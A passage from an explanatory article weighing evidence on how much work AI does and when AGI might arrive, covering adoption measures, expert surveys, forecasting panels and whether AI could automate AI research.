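The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a clerk who asks a chatbot for one letter a month counts the same as one who uses it all day. The share of working hours spent using AI is a better measure. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that this share was 5.7% for generative AI in August 2025. Potts (2026) writes in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that the bank's research still shows a gap between the industry's claims and what happens at work. Time spent using AI also doesn't show how much work the AI did. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools,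 cited by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption in 2026, but adoption would also be slow if useful systems had only just arrived. Agents passed the 15% break-even point in the freelance example only in July, and few companies could have reorganised since then. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's results suggest that models still fall short of that standard at office work, though a personal assistant wouldn't have to match a professional researcher.

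### What experts expected before the latest results

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and was not a random sample of the people who build the largest models.

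The result supports the view that AGI needs something new, but respondents weren't asked how much. Someone who expected one good idea about memory to be enough, and expected it to arrive in 2028, could have given the same answer as someone who expected to wait a century. The result also doesn't contradict Douglas and Bricken's forecast about office work, which doesn't require AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe whether scaling is enough as arguably the central disagreement about when AGI will arrive, and they discuss the speed of adoption separately.

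Forecast dates depend heavily on how surveyors word the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2116. Both questions told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it, although Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence that these answers are unstable than that adoption takes that long.

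The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of experts. In its first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast concerns AI's effects on society, so it doesn't include a date for a general system. In early 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put that date at about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of AGI than many common ones.

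All these forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the Riemann proof and the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. In the institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. Alpöge's guidance makes it debatable whether AI solved it, but experts in the lower group now have good reason to raise their estimates. The results bear less directly on forecasts about paid work, because most paid work has no equivalent of Lean to check it.

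The two dates could also affect each other if AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around this possibility, and its forecasts rely partly on METR's time horizon, which by its April 2026 update was doubling about every four months. If AI research is among the first kinds of work that present methods automate, the resulting systems might find whatever idea those methods lack. A general system could then arrive early even if the 76% are right about scaling. Sarma and colleagues describe the sceptical reply that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would replace them.

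Wang thinks the Riemann proof settles this, because AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that proof. But Lean could check each version of the proof very cheaply, while testing a new way of training large models can take weeks on thousands of expensive chips. Wang also lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. Even a system that could think of the missing idea might therefore have to wait for enough computers to test it.
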